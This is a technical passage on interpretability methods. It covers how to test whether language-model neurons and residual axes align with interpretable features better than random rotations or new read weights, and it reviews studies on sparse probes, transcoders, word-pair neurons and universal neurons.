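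Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, found such a case in an early layer of an image classifier. They grouped similar activations into clusters and used the clusters to define directions. The top images for these directions resembled one another more than the top images for single neurons did. (They found a gap in untrained networks too, so it need not come from learning.)

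The meaning of a comparison with PCA or ICA depends on the data. If the neurons are independent and have equal variance, PCA can't distinguish one set of axes from another, but ICA could recover the neurons themselves, as long as their values aren't normally distributed. In that case, a tie between the neurons and the ICA directions would confirm that the neurons are special.

Shuffling the labels breaks the link between the texts and the feature without changing the neuron axes. If the best neuron scores 0.3 on "plural noun" both before and after shuffling, the match is luck. This baseline shows what score chance alone can produce, but it doesn't compare neurons with other directions. The shuffle also has to preserve any structure in the data. If the texts come in pairs, one with the feature and one without, the labels should be swapped only within pairs.

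### Rotating activations or drawing new read weights

Two of these baselines are easy to confuse because both involve random mixing. If x is the vector that the MLP reads, W its matrix of input weights and f the nonlinearity, they are

rotated activations: Q f(Wx)

new read weights: f(W′x)

The rotation mixes values that the trained neurons have already computed. New read weights bypass the trained neurons and start again from x.

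The "social security" neuron from earlier shows the difference between rotating neuron outputs and using new read weights. Let a be 1 when the previous token is "social", and b be 1 when the current token is "security", with both 0 otherwise. Neuron A computes f(a + b − 1), where f is ReLU, and fires only on the pair. Neuron B computes f(a − b) and fires when "social" comes before some other word. A rotated axis such as 0.6A + 0.8B gives 0.6 for "social security" and 0.8 for "social" before another word. It is a worse detector than A, but it still includes A's output, which detects the pair. A unit with new read weights might compute f(0.6a − 0.8b), which is 0 for "social security" and 0.6 for "social" before another word, so no part of it detects the pair.

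A rotation therefore tests whether features line up with the neurons, given what the layer has computed. New read weights test whether training made the neurons compute anything more useful than random detectors would, and neurons could pass either test without passing the other.

Neurons could beat rotated axes without beating new read weights because of how the nonlinearity distributes their values. After ReLU, a neuron is often at zero and sometimes high. A rotated axis adds up thousands of such values, and if the neurons are fairly independent, the sum is roughly bell-shaped. A score that rewards rare, strong responses would then favour neurons over rotated axes even in a layer with random weights. If neurons instead beat new read weights but only tie with rotated axes, training would have made the layer informative without giving individual neurons any special role.

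One way to make new read weights comparable to the trained ones is to rotate the trained weights before the nonlinearity, so that W′ = QW, where Q is a random rotation matrix. Because (QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀW, the new weights together respond to each direction in x as strongly as the trained ones did, and only the individual patterns change. The tester should also choose each unit's threshold so that it fires about as often as a real neuron. In a gated MLP, both sets of read weights need replacing. This control is especially useful in the first layers, where x is still close to the current token's embedding, so even random read weights can produce values that depend strongly on the token.

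### The best rotation as a ceiling

A random baseline shows how well arbitrary axes match the features, but not how good a match is possible. De Varda and colleagues therefore also searched for the rotation that matches the features best. Ordinary gradient descent would stretch and skew the axes, so they wrote the rotation as Q = exp(S), where exp is the matrix exponential and Sᵀ = −S. Every such S gives a rotation, so the search can change S freely. It started from the native basis and adjusted S to improve the match on training data. They kept the rotation that did best on a second part of the data and scored it on a third.

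The native basis can then be placed on a scale between the two:

position = (native − random) / (best − random)

For example, suppose random axes score 0.30 and neurons score 0.35. That gain of 0.05 is a tenth of the best rotation's gain over random axes if the best rotation scores 0.80, but five sixths of it if the best rotation scores only 0.36.

One objection is that the search could fit a different rotation to each feature, while the same neurons have to represent all features. De Varda and colleagues tested this by fitting one rotation to all 16 of their tasks. The scores for each type of feature differed by at most 0.015 from those with separate rotations. But those tasks contain only 23 labels and ratings, and a rotation of a language model's residual stream has hundreds of axes to assign to them. With superposition, no rotation can give every feature its own axis. The ceiling is therefore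 a limit for the features in the test, and a model could score well below it even if it used its axes as efficiently as possible.

### The best of 3,072 random axes

The gap between native and random axes also depends on how the activations are spread out. Each MLP layer of the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons. Suppose their activations are independent, each with variance 1, and the feature equals the activation of neuron 1. The best native match then has a correlation of 1.0 with the feature.

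A rotated axis has weights u₁, u₂, …, u₃₀₇₂, whose squares add up to 1, and its value is

u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + … + u₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂

The variance of the weighted sum of neurons is the sum of the squared weights, which is 1. Its covariance with x₁ is u₁, because the other neurons are independent of x₁. Its correlation with the feature is therefore u₁.

The squares of these correlations also add up to 1 across all 3,072 rotated axes, so their typical size is 1/√3072, or about 0.018. They behave almost like draws from a normal distribution with that standard deviation. A draw lies more than 3.69 standard deviations from zero, in either direction, about once in 4,400 times, so there is an even chance that at least one of 3,072 draws lies that far out. The best rotated axis therefore typically reaches a correlation of 3.69 × 0.018, or about 0.07.

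Now suppose that nearly all the variance lies in 20 perpendicular dimensions, with equal and independent variation in each, and that the feature is the value z₁ along one of them. A random axis has a small overlap cᵢ with each of these dimensions. The other dimensions contribute almost nothing to its value, which is approximately c₁z₁ + … + c₂₀z₂₀. Its correlation with the feature is

r = c₁ / √(c₁² + … + c₂₀²)

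The overlaps are all small, but the division cancels their size and leaves one coordinate of a random unit vector in 20 dimensions. Its typical size is 1/√20, or 0.22. For a random unit vector in d dimensions, the probability density of a coordinate r is proportional to (1 − r²)^((d−3)/2). With d = 20, the chance that r is above 0.7 or below −0.7 is about 1 in 2,400. Among 3,072 axes, we would expect one or two values outside that range, and the largest absolute value is typically 0.72.

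The same calculation gives the values between these extremes:

| Equal dimensions that carry the variance | Typical best correlation among 3,072 random axes |
|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.07 |
| 300 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.72 |

If the 20 dimensions are 20 of the neurons, the best native match is still 1.0, but the gap between native and random shrinks from 0.93 to 0.28. A small gap can therefore reflect the shape of the data rather than poor alignment. If the 20 dimensions instead point in arbitrary directions, the best neuron would reach about 0.72 by luck, so we can't judge a neuron's 0.7 correlation with plural nouns without knowing what random axes achieve.

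Comparing the gap between neurons and random directions across early and late layers is risky, because the layers' activations may spread over different numbers of dimensions. A tester can check for this problem by treating a neuron's own value as the feature and finding the best match among the rotated axes. If that match is already 0.7, features that vary in the same dimensions are unlikely to produce a large gap in that layer.

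### Rules for a fair comparison

By the same arithmetic, a fair comparison needs as many random directions as neurons. In the 20-dimensional case with arbitrary axes, the best of 3,072 neurons reaches about 0.72, while a single random direction typically reaches about 0.2. Comparing the two would show a large advantage for neurons where none exists. Klindt and colleagues used 256 clusters in their main comparison because the layer had 256 neurons. But when they looked for pairs of neurons that become more interpretable when added together, they had 32,640 pairs to search, which gave them far more chances to find a striking result than the 256 single neurons did. Raw counts from layers of different widths aren't comparable either. Zhou and colleagues found many more detected concepts after widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units.

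The tester should also choose the best axis on one set of texts and score it on another. With only 100 texts, the best of 3,072 neurons unrelated to the feature would typically show a correlation of about 0.36, but on new texts the correlation would drop to around zero. The 0.36 is close to the figure for 100 dimensions above because 100 values with their mean removed form a vector in 99 dimensions. De Varda and colleagues match axes to features with a method from Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They used 60% of the examples to choose the axis, 20% to score it, and the remaining 20% to tune the best rotation. Some examples are pairs of nearly identical sentences, and they kept both members of a pair in the same part so that the test sentences would be new.

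A comparison needs several random rotations, because any one of them can be unusually good or bad. De Varda and colleagues averaged over ten. But even if the native basis were no different from a random one, it would beat all ten about once in eleven tries. Ten rotations are therefore too few to draw a conclusion about a single layer and feature. A test needs either more rotations or agreement across many models. De Varda and colleagues relied on agreement across 12 models.

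Sign can also make the comparison unfair, though less obviously. A random axis is equally likely to point in either of two opposite directions, but the neurons' signs are fixed. In the late layers of the largest GPT-2, De Varda and colleagues found that all residual coordinates lean the same way along one shared direction. Counting only positive correlations would put these native axes at a disadvantage, because only the random axes could match targets of either sign. De Varda and colleagues instead matched on the size of the correlation and fixed its sign on the training data. For gated neurons, the split by sign described earlier also solves the problem.

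A fair baseline should also account for thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues set negative values to zero for their random directions, but each direction is still active on everything to one side of a plane through the origin. A learned feature with a negative bias is active only well beyond that plane, and its rarer responses may be easier to describe. To check this, Cunningham and colleagues let only a fixed number of PCA or ICA directions be active at once, equal to the average number of active features in their autoencoder. The restriction explained only a small part of the autoencoder's advantage. A neuron also has a learned threshold that a mixture of neurons lacks, so a comparison of neurons with random directions should include the same check. Bau and colleagues had earlier dealt with the problem by comparing every unit, rotated or not, on its own top 0.5% of values.

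A few tokens with extreme activations can dominate a correlation. De Varda and colleagues found that in most of their models, the first token of a text, and sometimes the last, had activations orders of magnitude larger than those of other tokens. Including these tokens inflated the results, so they removed the first token from every sentence, and the last one when it was punctuation or a special token.

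## Testing single neurons against labelled features

Comparing neurons with random directions requires a score for how well each direction matches a feature. Researchers often get this score by probing. They label text for a feature and check how well a simple classifier can predict the labels from the model's activations. An ordinary probe uses all the coordinates, so it can compensate for any rotation and can't show whether the choice of axes matters. A sparse probe is limited to k coordinates, so with k = 1 it tests a single neuron.

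Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. A comparison of neurons with random axes takes five steps:

1. Collect tokens that have the feature and tokens that don't.
2. Record every neuron's activation at each token, and split the examples into a training set and a test set.
3. On the training set, choose the best neuron (or the best k) and fit a classifier to it.
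4. Score the classifier on the test set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random axes in place of the neurons.

The first step needs the most judgement. If the examples without the feature "politician" are random words, a neuron that responds to any person's name will look like a politician neuron. If those examples are all names of other people, a neuron that responds to politics in general will look like one too. For "prime factors", Gurnee and colleagues used 2,000 short passages ending in that phrase, 4,000 ending in "prime" followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in "factors" preceded by a different word. A neuron that responds to only one of the two words does badly on this test.

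Only a fifth of these passages have the feature, so always answering "no" would be right 80% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues therefore gave both classes equal total weight in training and reported the F1 score instead of accuracy. Precision is the share of the classifier's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

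The neuron from the earlier example, which fired on 100 cases of "prime factors" and 100 of "International Coven", has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

### Choosing the neurons

For k = 1, a computer can try every neuron. But a layer of Pythia-1B has 8,192 neurons and therefore about 92 billion possible sets of three, so larger sets need a shortcut. The simplest is to rank neurons by how much their average activation differs between the two classes. Gurnee and colleagues compared this with four more elaborate methods, one of which provably finds the best set if it runs long enough. The choice of method hardly mattered, and a single chosen neuron had an F1 of 0.82 to 0.83 under all five, averaged over models and features with the best layer for each.

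A neuron picked at random scored 0.57. The difference isn't evidence for neurons, because it compares the best of thousands with a single draw.

The classifier can distort the comparison too. Antverg and Belinkov ranked residual coordinates, which they call neurons, in layers 2, 7 and 12 of two multilingual models. They tested these rankings, their reversals and random rankings with two classifiers, one linear and one that assumes bell-shaped activations, on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In about half of the combinations, the original rankings beat the random one and the random one beat the reversed ones, as expected. In the rest, one classifier could do better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking.

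A tester should use the same classifier for neurons and random directions, and it should suit both. A classifier that works best on bell-shaped values would give random directions an advantage unrelated to features, because their values are closer to bell-shaped than a single neuron's.

Antverg and Belinkov also checked for memorisation by giving each word an arbitrary label and testing whether a probe could learn it. The bell-curve classifier was more prone to memorising than the linear one. Memorisation is a particular risk in early layers, where activations still largely identify the current token. A probe for "plural noun" could succeed there by recognising a few common nouns, unless it is tested on words outside the training set. Probes that read only one neuron can memorise little, which is one argument for using them.

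### What changes as k grows

The score at k = 1 shows how well the best single neuron detects the feature, and the scores at higher k show how widely the feature is spread across neurons. Suppose 100 of 1,000 passages contain "social security", and three neurons each fire on all 100. Each neuron also fires on one in nine of the other passages, independently of the other two. A probe answers "yes" only if all the neurons it reads are firing.

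| Neurons read | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A neuron dedicated to the phrase would score close to 1 at k = 1, and adding neurons would hardly raise the score. If hundreds of neurons each carried a little of the feature, the score would rise slowly as k increased.

When Gurnee and colleagues probed for whether a statement was false, accuracy rose slowly as the probe used more neurons, reaching 90% only at about 1,024. They suspected that the probe was detecting the model's response to unexpected endings rather than falsehood itself. Information about prefixes and suffixes wasn't concentrated in a few neurons either, although a probe using all neurons detected them fairly well. They argued that a token's embedding already contains its spelling, so the model doesn't have to compute it again. If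 so, some of the features closest to the input may have no matching neuron in any layer, and a test that used only such features would underestimate how well early neurons match interpretable features.

A probe's score can rise with k, the number of neurons it uses, even without superposition. A probe for "athlete" could need several neurons because each one covers a different sport. The tester can recognise this case because only one of the neurons fires for any given athlete. A feature such as "living female soccer player" is harder to distinguish from superposition. It could combine three neurons that each have a clear meaning, and all three would fire together, as neurons in superposition do.

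### Word pairs in the early layers of Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included parts of speech, verb tenses, programming languages and 21 word pairs. The neurons that looked most dedicated to a single feature were mostly in middle layers and tracked the kind of text, such as French or Go code. For each word pair, many individual neurons in early layers almost perfectly distinguished the pair from passages containing only one of its words.

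On a wider range of text, these neurons turned out to be polysemantic, like neuron 111. That alone doesn't establish superposition, so the researchers' argument depends on two further claims. The first is that the model has more features than neurons. In support, they reasoned that GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons but probably has information about more people than that, and that it has to piece most names together from several tokens.

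The second claim is that the neuron axes are meaningful, so a model with fewer features would give them their own neurons. To support it, Gurnee and colleagues ran the random-basis comparison mentioned earlier on layers 1 to 4 of the 16-layer Pythia-1B. They multiplied the activations by a matrix of normally distributed random numbers, giving as many random mixtures as neurons. In each basis, they took the 100 axes with the largest difference between class averages, fitted a probe with k = 1 to each, and compared the 50 best test scores. They averaged the random scores over five such matrices. The neurons predicted the word pairs better than the mixtures did. For most pairs, between one and five neurons stood out, but the rest of the top 50 also scored well.

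They also compared the two bases at higher k, using the probe's logistic loss, which penalises confident wrong answers. Probes on neurons generally had the lower loss. The loss fell steadily as k grew, then abruptly stopped falling. They suggested that the value of k where this happened might show how many neurons the model uses for a word pair.

This control meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison, since it searches equally many axes in both bases and scores them on new examples. It uses only five random bases, so the result depends on the pattern across word pairs and layers. The method of picking 100 axes may even put neurons at a disadvantage. It favours axes with large values, so it could leave out a neuron that detects the phrase perfectly but always has small activations. This matters less for random mixtures, which all have similar scales.

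Gurnee and colleagues gave another reason to think the control understates the advantage of neurons. Passages with "prime factors" are usually about mathematics, while many with "prime" and another word are not. A random mixture can therefore score well by detecting the topic rather than the phrase.

The control mixes activations after the nonlinearity, so it can't show whether training caused the difference. Testing this would require the baseline with new read weights.

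Gurnee and colleagues also based their case for superposition on the large weights and negative biases mentioned earlier. They worked out what weights a model would need to store n features in only two dimensions if just one feature is present at a time. The features are evenly spaced points on a circle of radius α, and one neuron reads each feature. The neuron takes the dot product of its own point with the stored one, adds a bias b and applies ReLU. The dot product is α² for its own feature and α² cos(2π/n) for the nearest neighbours. To output 1 for its own feature and 0 for all others, the neuron needs

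α² + b = 1  and  α² cos(2π/n) + b = 0

which gives α² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/n)). For 5 features, α² is about 1.4 and b about −0.4. For 100 features they are about 507 and −506. Packing in more features thus requires larger weights and more negative biases, which is the pattern they found in the first quarter of the MLP layers. However, this construction has one neuron for every feature. It describes crowding in the residual stream that the neurons read, and as they acknowledged, it bears only indirectly on crowding among the neurons themselves.

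### Read directions against residual axes in GPT-2

In his MIT master's thesis, *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, Kearney (2023) made an early direct comparison of different sets of directions. For each of 12 concepts, he took 5,000 tokens with the concept and 5,000 without it from the Brown corpus, a standard collection of English texts, and balanced the two groups by token and position where possible. Each direction turned a token's residual stream into a single number. He used half of the tokens to set a threshold on that number, measured accuracy on the other half (guessing gives 0.5), and reported the best direction in each set.

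The sets included the residual axes, the neurons' read directions (input weights wᵢ) and their write directions (output vectors vᵢ). The results below are for the residual stream after attention in layer 1, where that layer's MLP reads it. The second column is an estimate explained below.

| Concept | Residual axes | Estimate for four times as many axes | Read directions | Write directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
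| Token repeats an earlier one | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Plural noun | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Past-tense verb | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Adverb | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inside a noun phrase | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Third-to-last token of a sentence | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Subject of a verb | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The read directions have a large advantage on repeated tokens and almost none on sentence position. Being near the end of a sentence is a strange feature to expect at this point, because GPT-2 processes only the text so far and has to predict when a sentence will end.

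GPT-2 has four times as many neurons as residual coordinates, so the read directions had more chances to score well by luck. By the calculation used earlier for 3,072 random axes, the best of 1,024 random directions typically lies 3.40 standard deviations from zero and the best of 4,096 lies 3.76 away, so the best overlap with a feature grows by about 11%. If both classes have bell-shaped values with equal spread, an accuracy of 0.61 means that the class averages are 0.56 standard deviations apart. Increasing that distance by 11%, to 0.62 standard deviations, raises the accuracy to 0.62. The larger number of neurons therefore explains about 0.01 of the 0.33 gap on repeated tokens, but about half of the 0.02 gap on sentence position.

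Kearney seems to have picked the best direction by its accuracy on the test half. With 5,000 test tokens, this raises the accuracy of even useless directions to about 0.52, but the effect is almost the same for both sets.

The comparison did not include random directions. The nearest substitutes were three sets of singular vectors, which are perpendicular directions calculated from a matrix. Kearney took them from the read weights, the write weights and the residual streams of the sample tokens. Each set should contain as many directions as there are residual axes, so each amounts to a rotation of those axes, though not a random one. All three sets scored 0.60 to 0.62 on repeated tokens, about the same as the axes. The axes did clearly better on some other concepts. For plural nouns, the axes scored 0.84 on the embedding, while the singular vectors scored at most 0.70. For whether a token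 is the last one in its word, the axes scored 0.81 after the MLP in layer 9, while the singular vectors scored at most 0.71.

Kearney concluded that the read directions were the best set for most concepts, and took this as support for the idea that MLP neurons have a privileged basis. The success of the write directions fits that idea less well, because no nonlinearity follows them. He found a partial explanation in the weights, which show that many neurons write along nearly the same line that they read, either strengthening what is there or erasing it. Such neurons seemed to be most common in layer 1.

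Unlike the Pythia control, Kearney's test also used the dot product of a read direction with the residual stream, without the nonlinearity. This makes little difference for a probe with a single threshold, because the nonlinearity preserves the order of positive values. But it means he compared neurons with other ways of reading the residual stream, as in the baseline with new read weights, rather than with mixtures of neuron outputs. The Pythia control left open whether training gave early neurons better read directions than arbitrary ones. Kearney's results suggest that they are much better, but can't settle the question, because the two studies used different models and features, and his alternatives weren't random. Scoring 4,096 random directions on the same tokens would be a simple check.

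It is also unclear which GPT-2 he tested. The thesis names GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, but all 12 tables of results stop at layer 11. This matches the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers numbered from 0. The estimate above hardly changes, because both models have four neurons per residual coordinate and layer 1 is early in both. But the later results read differently, because layer 11 is the end of the small model and only halfway through the medium one. By that layer, the advantage had shrunk to 0.63 against 0.60 on repeated tokens and 0.71 against 0.70 on past-tense verbs.

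### High scores without dedicated neurons

A probe for a feature can score almost perfectly using a neuron that mostly responds to something else. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95. Titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were on section headings. Headings are so rare among randomly chosen tokens that they barely lowered the score.

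Shabalin and Piotrowski showed in 2026 how large this problem is for word pairs. They compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP using a large dictionary of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. On 113 classification tasks, with the best layer chosen for each, single neurons did at least as well on average as single transcoder features in all eight models tested. Transcoders did consistently better only on the word pairs from the Pythia study, so the researchers built a larger test of those.

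The test used 1,500 word pairs from a billion tokens of web text, chosen because their words occur together far more often than by chance. For each pair, it used 1,600 passages that contained the pair and 1,600 that contained only one of its words. It covered layers 0 to 5 of three models, all within the first fifth of each model's layers.

Their measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the pair scores higher than one without it. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They report a mean AUC of 0.988 for neurons, but in their layer-by-layer results for Gemma 3 4B, a single neuron reached only 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer. Eight neurons together reached 0.98 to 0.99, and single transcoder features reached 0.96 to 0.99.

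For each pair, they then took the best single neuron from the six layers, found the text on which it was most active, and checked whether that text contained the pair. They did the same for the transcoder features.

| Model | Units tested | Strongest activation on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Transcoder features | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Features of a plain transcoder | 2.6% |
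| Qwen 3 4B | Features of a Matryoshka transcoder | 21.7% |

The high AUC and the near-zero match rate are compatible because the probe's data included only passages with at least one of the phrase's two words. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on "prime factors", less than 1 on "prime" or "factors" alone, and 10 on "International Coven". Its AUC for "prime factors" on those passages is 1, but its strongest activations are all on "International Coven".

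Accuracy on a test with equal numbers of tokens with and without a word pair can overstate how well a neuron detects that pair in ordinary text, especially when the pair is rare. The rarest pairs that Shabalin and Piotrowski allowed occur about three times per million tokens. If a neuron fires on every occurrence and on only 0.1% of other tokens, a million tokens will produce about 3 correct detections and 1,000 false ones. The same neuron would be right 99.95% of the time in the balanced test.

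The match rate also has problems as a measure. Unlike the plain transcoder, the Matryoshka transcoder is also trained to do well with only the first part of its dictionary. The two had similar AUCs, but their match rates differed by a factor of eight. Shabalin and Piotrowski concluded that the gap reflects the training method more than the quality of the features. They were also unsure whether the original model represents word pairs the way the transcoder features do.

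This experiment shows that early neurons in these models aren't dedicated to the word pairs they detect, which agrees with what Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia. It doesn't show whether neurons match features better than random directions do, because it didn't include random directions. Even if it had, the match rate couldn't have shown neurons doing better, since they scored 0% and random directions can't score lower. The result therefore neither supports nor undermines Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of neurons with random directions.

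The highest match rate for neurons came from Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of each MLP into separate groups of neurons, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Each layer has 128 experts with 704 neurons each, and a token uses 8 experts. The strongest activation fell on the target pair in 20.1% of cases for neurons in these experts, compared with 0.9% for the neurons that process every token.

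Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the higher rate to the number of neurons. The experts have about 90,000 neurons per layer, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B, so more of them can specialise. The choice of experts may also contribute, because a neuron can't respond to a phrase that the model sends to other experts. A random baseline for such a model would have to mix neurons within one expert, since the model rarely computes neurons from two given experts for the same token.

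## Rotating the axes of trained language models

Of the tests on labelled features so far, only the one on Pythia-1B compared neurons with random mixtures. In November 2026, de Varda and colleagues published a much broader comparison, covering five kinds of feature and 12 language models of up to 3 billion parameters. But it rotates residual coordinates rather than neurons. Nine of the models are transformers: four sizes of GPT-2, two of Llama 3.2, and one each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Pythia. The other three are Mamba models, which carry information from token to token in a running state instead of using attention.

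### The matching score

For each sentence, de Varda and colleagues averaged the residual stream over the tokens, which gives one number per coordinate. Let Xᵢ be the values of coordinate i across the examples, Yⱼ the values of feature j, and ρ the correlation. On the training examples they picked the best coordinate for each feature:

m(j) = the i for which |ρ(Xᵢ, Yⱼ)| is largest

They then scored that choice on the test examples. If sⱼ is the sign of the training correlation,

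score = average over j of sⱼ · ρ(X_m(j), Yⱼ)

Suppose three coordinates have training correlations of 0.30, −0.42 and 0.10 with how pleasant a word is. The rule picks the second coordinate and flips its sign. If that coordinate's correlation on new words is −0.38 before the flip, the score is 0.38.

They repeated this with partial rotations in steps of a tenth, up to a fully random one. They report giving every coordinate the same variance before rotating. Otherwise, the residual stream's few oversized coordinates would dominate every mixture. All the random axes would then respond to much the same thing, and could do worse than the native axes for that reason alone.

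Three of the five feature sets consist of pairs of correct and incorrect examples, which the axis has to distinguish. The morphology pairs add a right or wrong ending to an invented word. The syntax pairs cover 12 kinds of grammatical rule. The hypernymy pairs test category membership, as in "caterpillars, and other insects" against "caterpillars, and other gems". The other two sets use people's ratings of 13,372 words. The perceptual ratings describe how strongly a word evokes each of six senses, and the affective ratings describe how pleasant, exciting and controllable the thing it names feels. "Panic", for example, rates as unpleasant, highly exciting and hard to control.

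The table gives results averaged over all layers after the embedding. The best rotation is the one de Varda and colleagues fitted to each task.

| Feature set | Size | Native minus random | Models with a positive gap | Score of the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 998 pairs | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Syntax | 12,000 pairs | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Hypernymy | 551 pairs | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
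| Perceptual ratings | 13,372 words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Affective ratings | 13,372 words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The native axes do better in every set, and the score falls as the rotation grows. If native axes were no better than random ones, the probability of a positive gap in all 12 models would be about 1 in 4,000. The models aren't fully independent, since four are GPT-2s and three are Mambas, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

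The gaps are small, though. Half the examples in the paired sets are correct, so we can convert a correlation into an accuracy. If the values are normally distributed with the same spread in both halves, a correlation of r corresponds to an accuracy of Φ(r/√(1 − r²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best rotation's correlation of 0.78 on syntax corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. Adding 0.018 to a correlation between 0.1 and 0.6 raises accuracy by only about one percentage point. The average syntax gap was positive for all 12 kinds of rule, ranging from 0.003 to 0.045, but significant for only eight.

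The native axes improve on random axes by much less than the best rotation does. On syntax, their gain is less than a tenth of the best rotation's, unless random axes already score above 0.6. De Varda and colleagues call the native axes "partially canonical", meaning they are neither arbitrary nor close to one feature per coordinate.

Another version of the test replaced the features with brain recordings from people who read 627 sentences in a scanner. All the correlations were tiny. In one experiment, across all the brain locations that respond to language, random axes scored 0.037, native axes 0.044 and the best rotation 0.057. The native axes were therefore about a third of the way from random to the best rotation, much further than on syntax.

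### A quarter of the way through the model

De Varda and colleagues also report the gap at four depths. The shallowest is a quarter of the way through the model, after layer 3 of 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and layer 12 of 48 in the largest.

| Feature set | Gap at a quarter of the depth | Models with a positive gap | Gap at the last layer | Models with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.068 | 11 of 12 | 0.023 | 9 of 12 |
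| Perceptual ratings | 0.057 | 12 of 12 | 0.042 | 11 of 12 |
| Affective ratings | 0.027 | 10 of 12 | 0.033 | 9 of 12 |
| Morphology | 0.019 | 8 of 12 | 0.084 | 12 of 12 |
| Syntax | 0.013 | 9 of 12 | 0.027 | 10 of 12 |

All of these gaps are statistically significant except the early gap for morphology. So the advantage of native axes extends beyond late layers, and for hypernymy it is three times as large early on as at the end.

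The differences between rows are harder to interpret. A coordinate can't match grammatical correctness until the model has computed whether the sentence is correct. If an early layer holds little of that information, native and random axes will both score badly and the gap between them will be small, however well the native axes match the information the layer does hold. Ratings of single words depend less on earlier computation. As noted earlier, the gap also depends on how many dimensions the activations fill.

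A quarter of the depth is also the latest point that counts as early here. The results don't cover the first layer or two, where the model joins pieces of words and detects word pairs. Even if they did, averaging over a sentence's tokens would hide most such features. If a coordinate jumps by 6 on one word of a twelve-word sentence, the sentence average moves by only 0.5. The rated words don't have this problem, because de Varda and colleagues averaged over only the tokens of each word.

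### Sparse readouts and the effect of training

The matching score uses only the best coordinate for each feature. To see how widely information about a feature is spread, de Varda and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the feature from all coordinates. They then measured the kurtosis of the regression weights, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. In every model, the weights were more concentrated in the native basis than after random rotation, for both the pairs and the ratings. The native axes thus have an advantage for small groups of coordinates as well as for single ones. De Varda and colleagues suggest that this concentration helps a model keep different kinds of information from interfering with each other, but they didn't test this.

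Training produces most of the gap between native and random axes. The researchers followed Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, through 29 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they matched the coordinates of two models that differed in their random starting weights and in the order of their training data. The gap averaged 0.003 before training, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. The largest increase came after step 30,000 of 143,000. These figures measure whether the same axes recur in another model, and the researchers didn't track how well the axes matched nameable features during training.

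De Varda and colleagues suspect that Adam causes this effect through the weights that connect neurons to residual coordinates. A coordinate that ends up receiving most of its input from a few neurons may respond to the same things they do. If so, the residual axes are special only because of the neurons that feed them, and the neurons themselves should show a larger gap. They left that for future work.

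Evidence from outside language also gives a reason to expect a larger gap. Khosla and colleagues tested image and sound networks and the sensory areas of the brain, and found that axes recur between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between networks and brains. De Varda and colleagues report that the native axes in those systems are much closer to the best rotation than the residual axes of language models are. They suggest that language requires one vector to carry grammar, word meaning and reasoning at once, which leaves less room for dedicated axes. A simpler explanation is that units in image networks usually pass through a nonlinearity one at a time, while residual coordinates don't. Rotating the MLP neurons of a language model would help to decide between these two explanations. If the neurons were also far from the best rotation,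 the nonlinearity couldn't explain the whole difference.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared MLP neurons with random mixtures of neurons to find out whether separately trained models develop the same neurons. The researchers used five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random seeds, and recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens of text.

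For each neuron in the first model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron anywhere in each of the other four. High correlations can arise by luck when there are 98,304 candidates, so they built a baseline. They mixed the neurons within each layer of the other model at random, as in the Pythia-1B test, and found the best match among those mixtures. The result for each neuron is its excess correlation:

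excess = average over the other models of (best match among neurons − best match among mixtures)

If a neuron's best matches average 0.8 among neurons and 0.2 among mixtures, its excess is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledged was arbitrary. By this standard, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and higher (4.2%) in the smallest GPT-2.

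The other 95% or more may be meaningful too, since a neuron can exceed the mixtures by 0.3 and still miss the threshold, or track a clear feature that no neuron in the other models tracks. But before the nonlinearity, most neurons' values had a roughly bell-shaped distribution, as mixtures' values do. Universal neurons' values were usually negative and occasionally very high, as expected of a detector for something specific.

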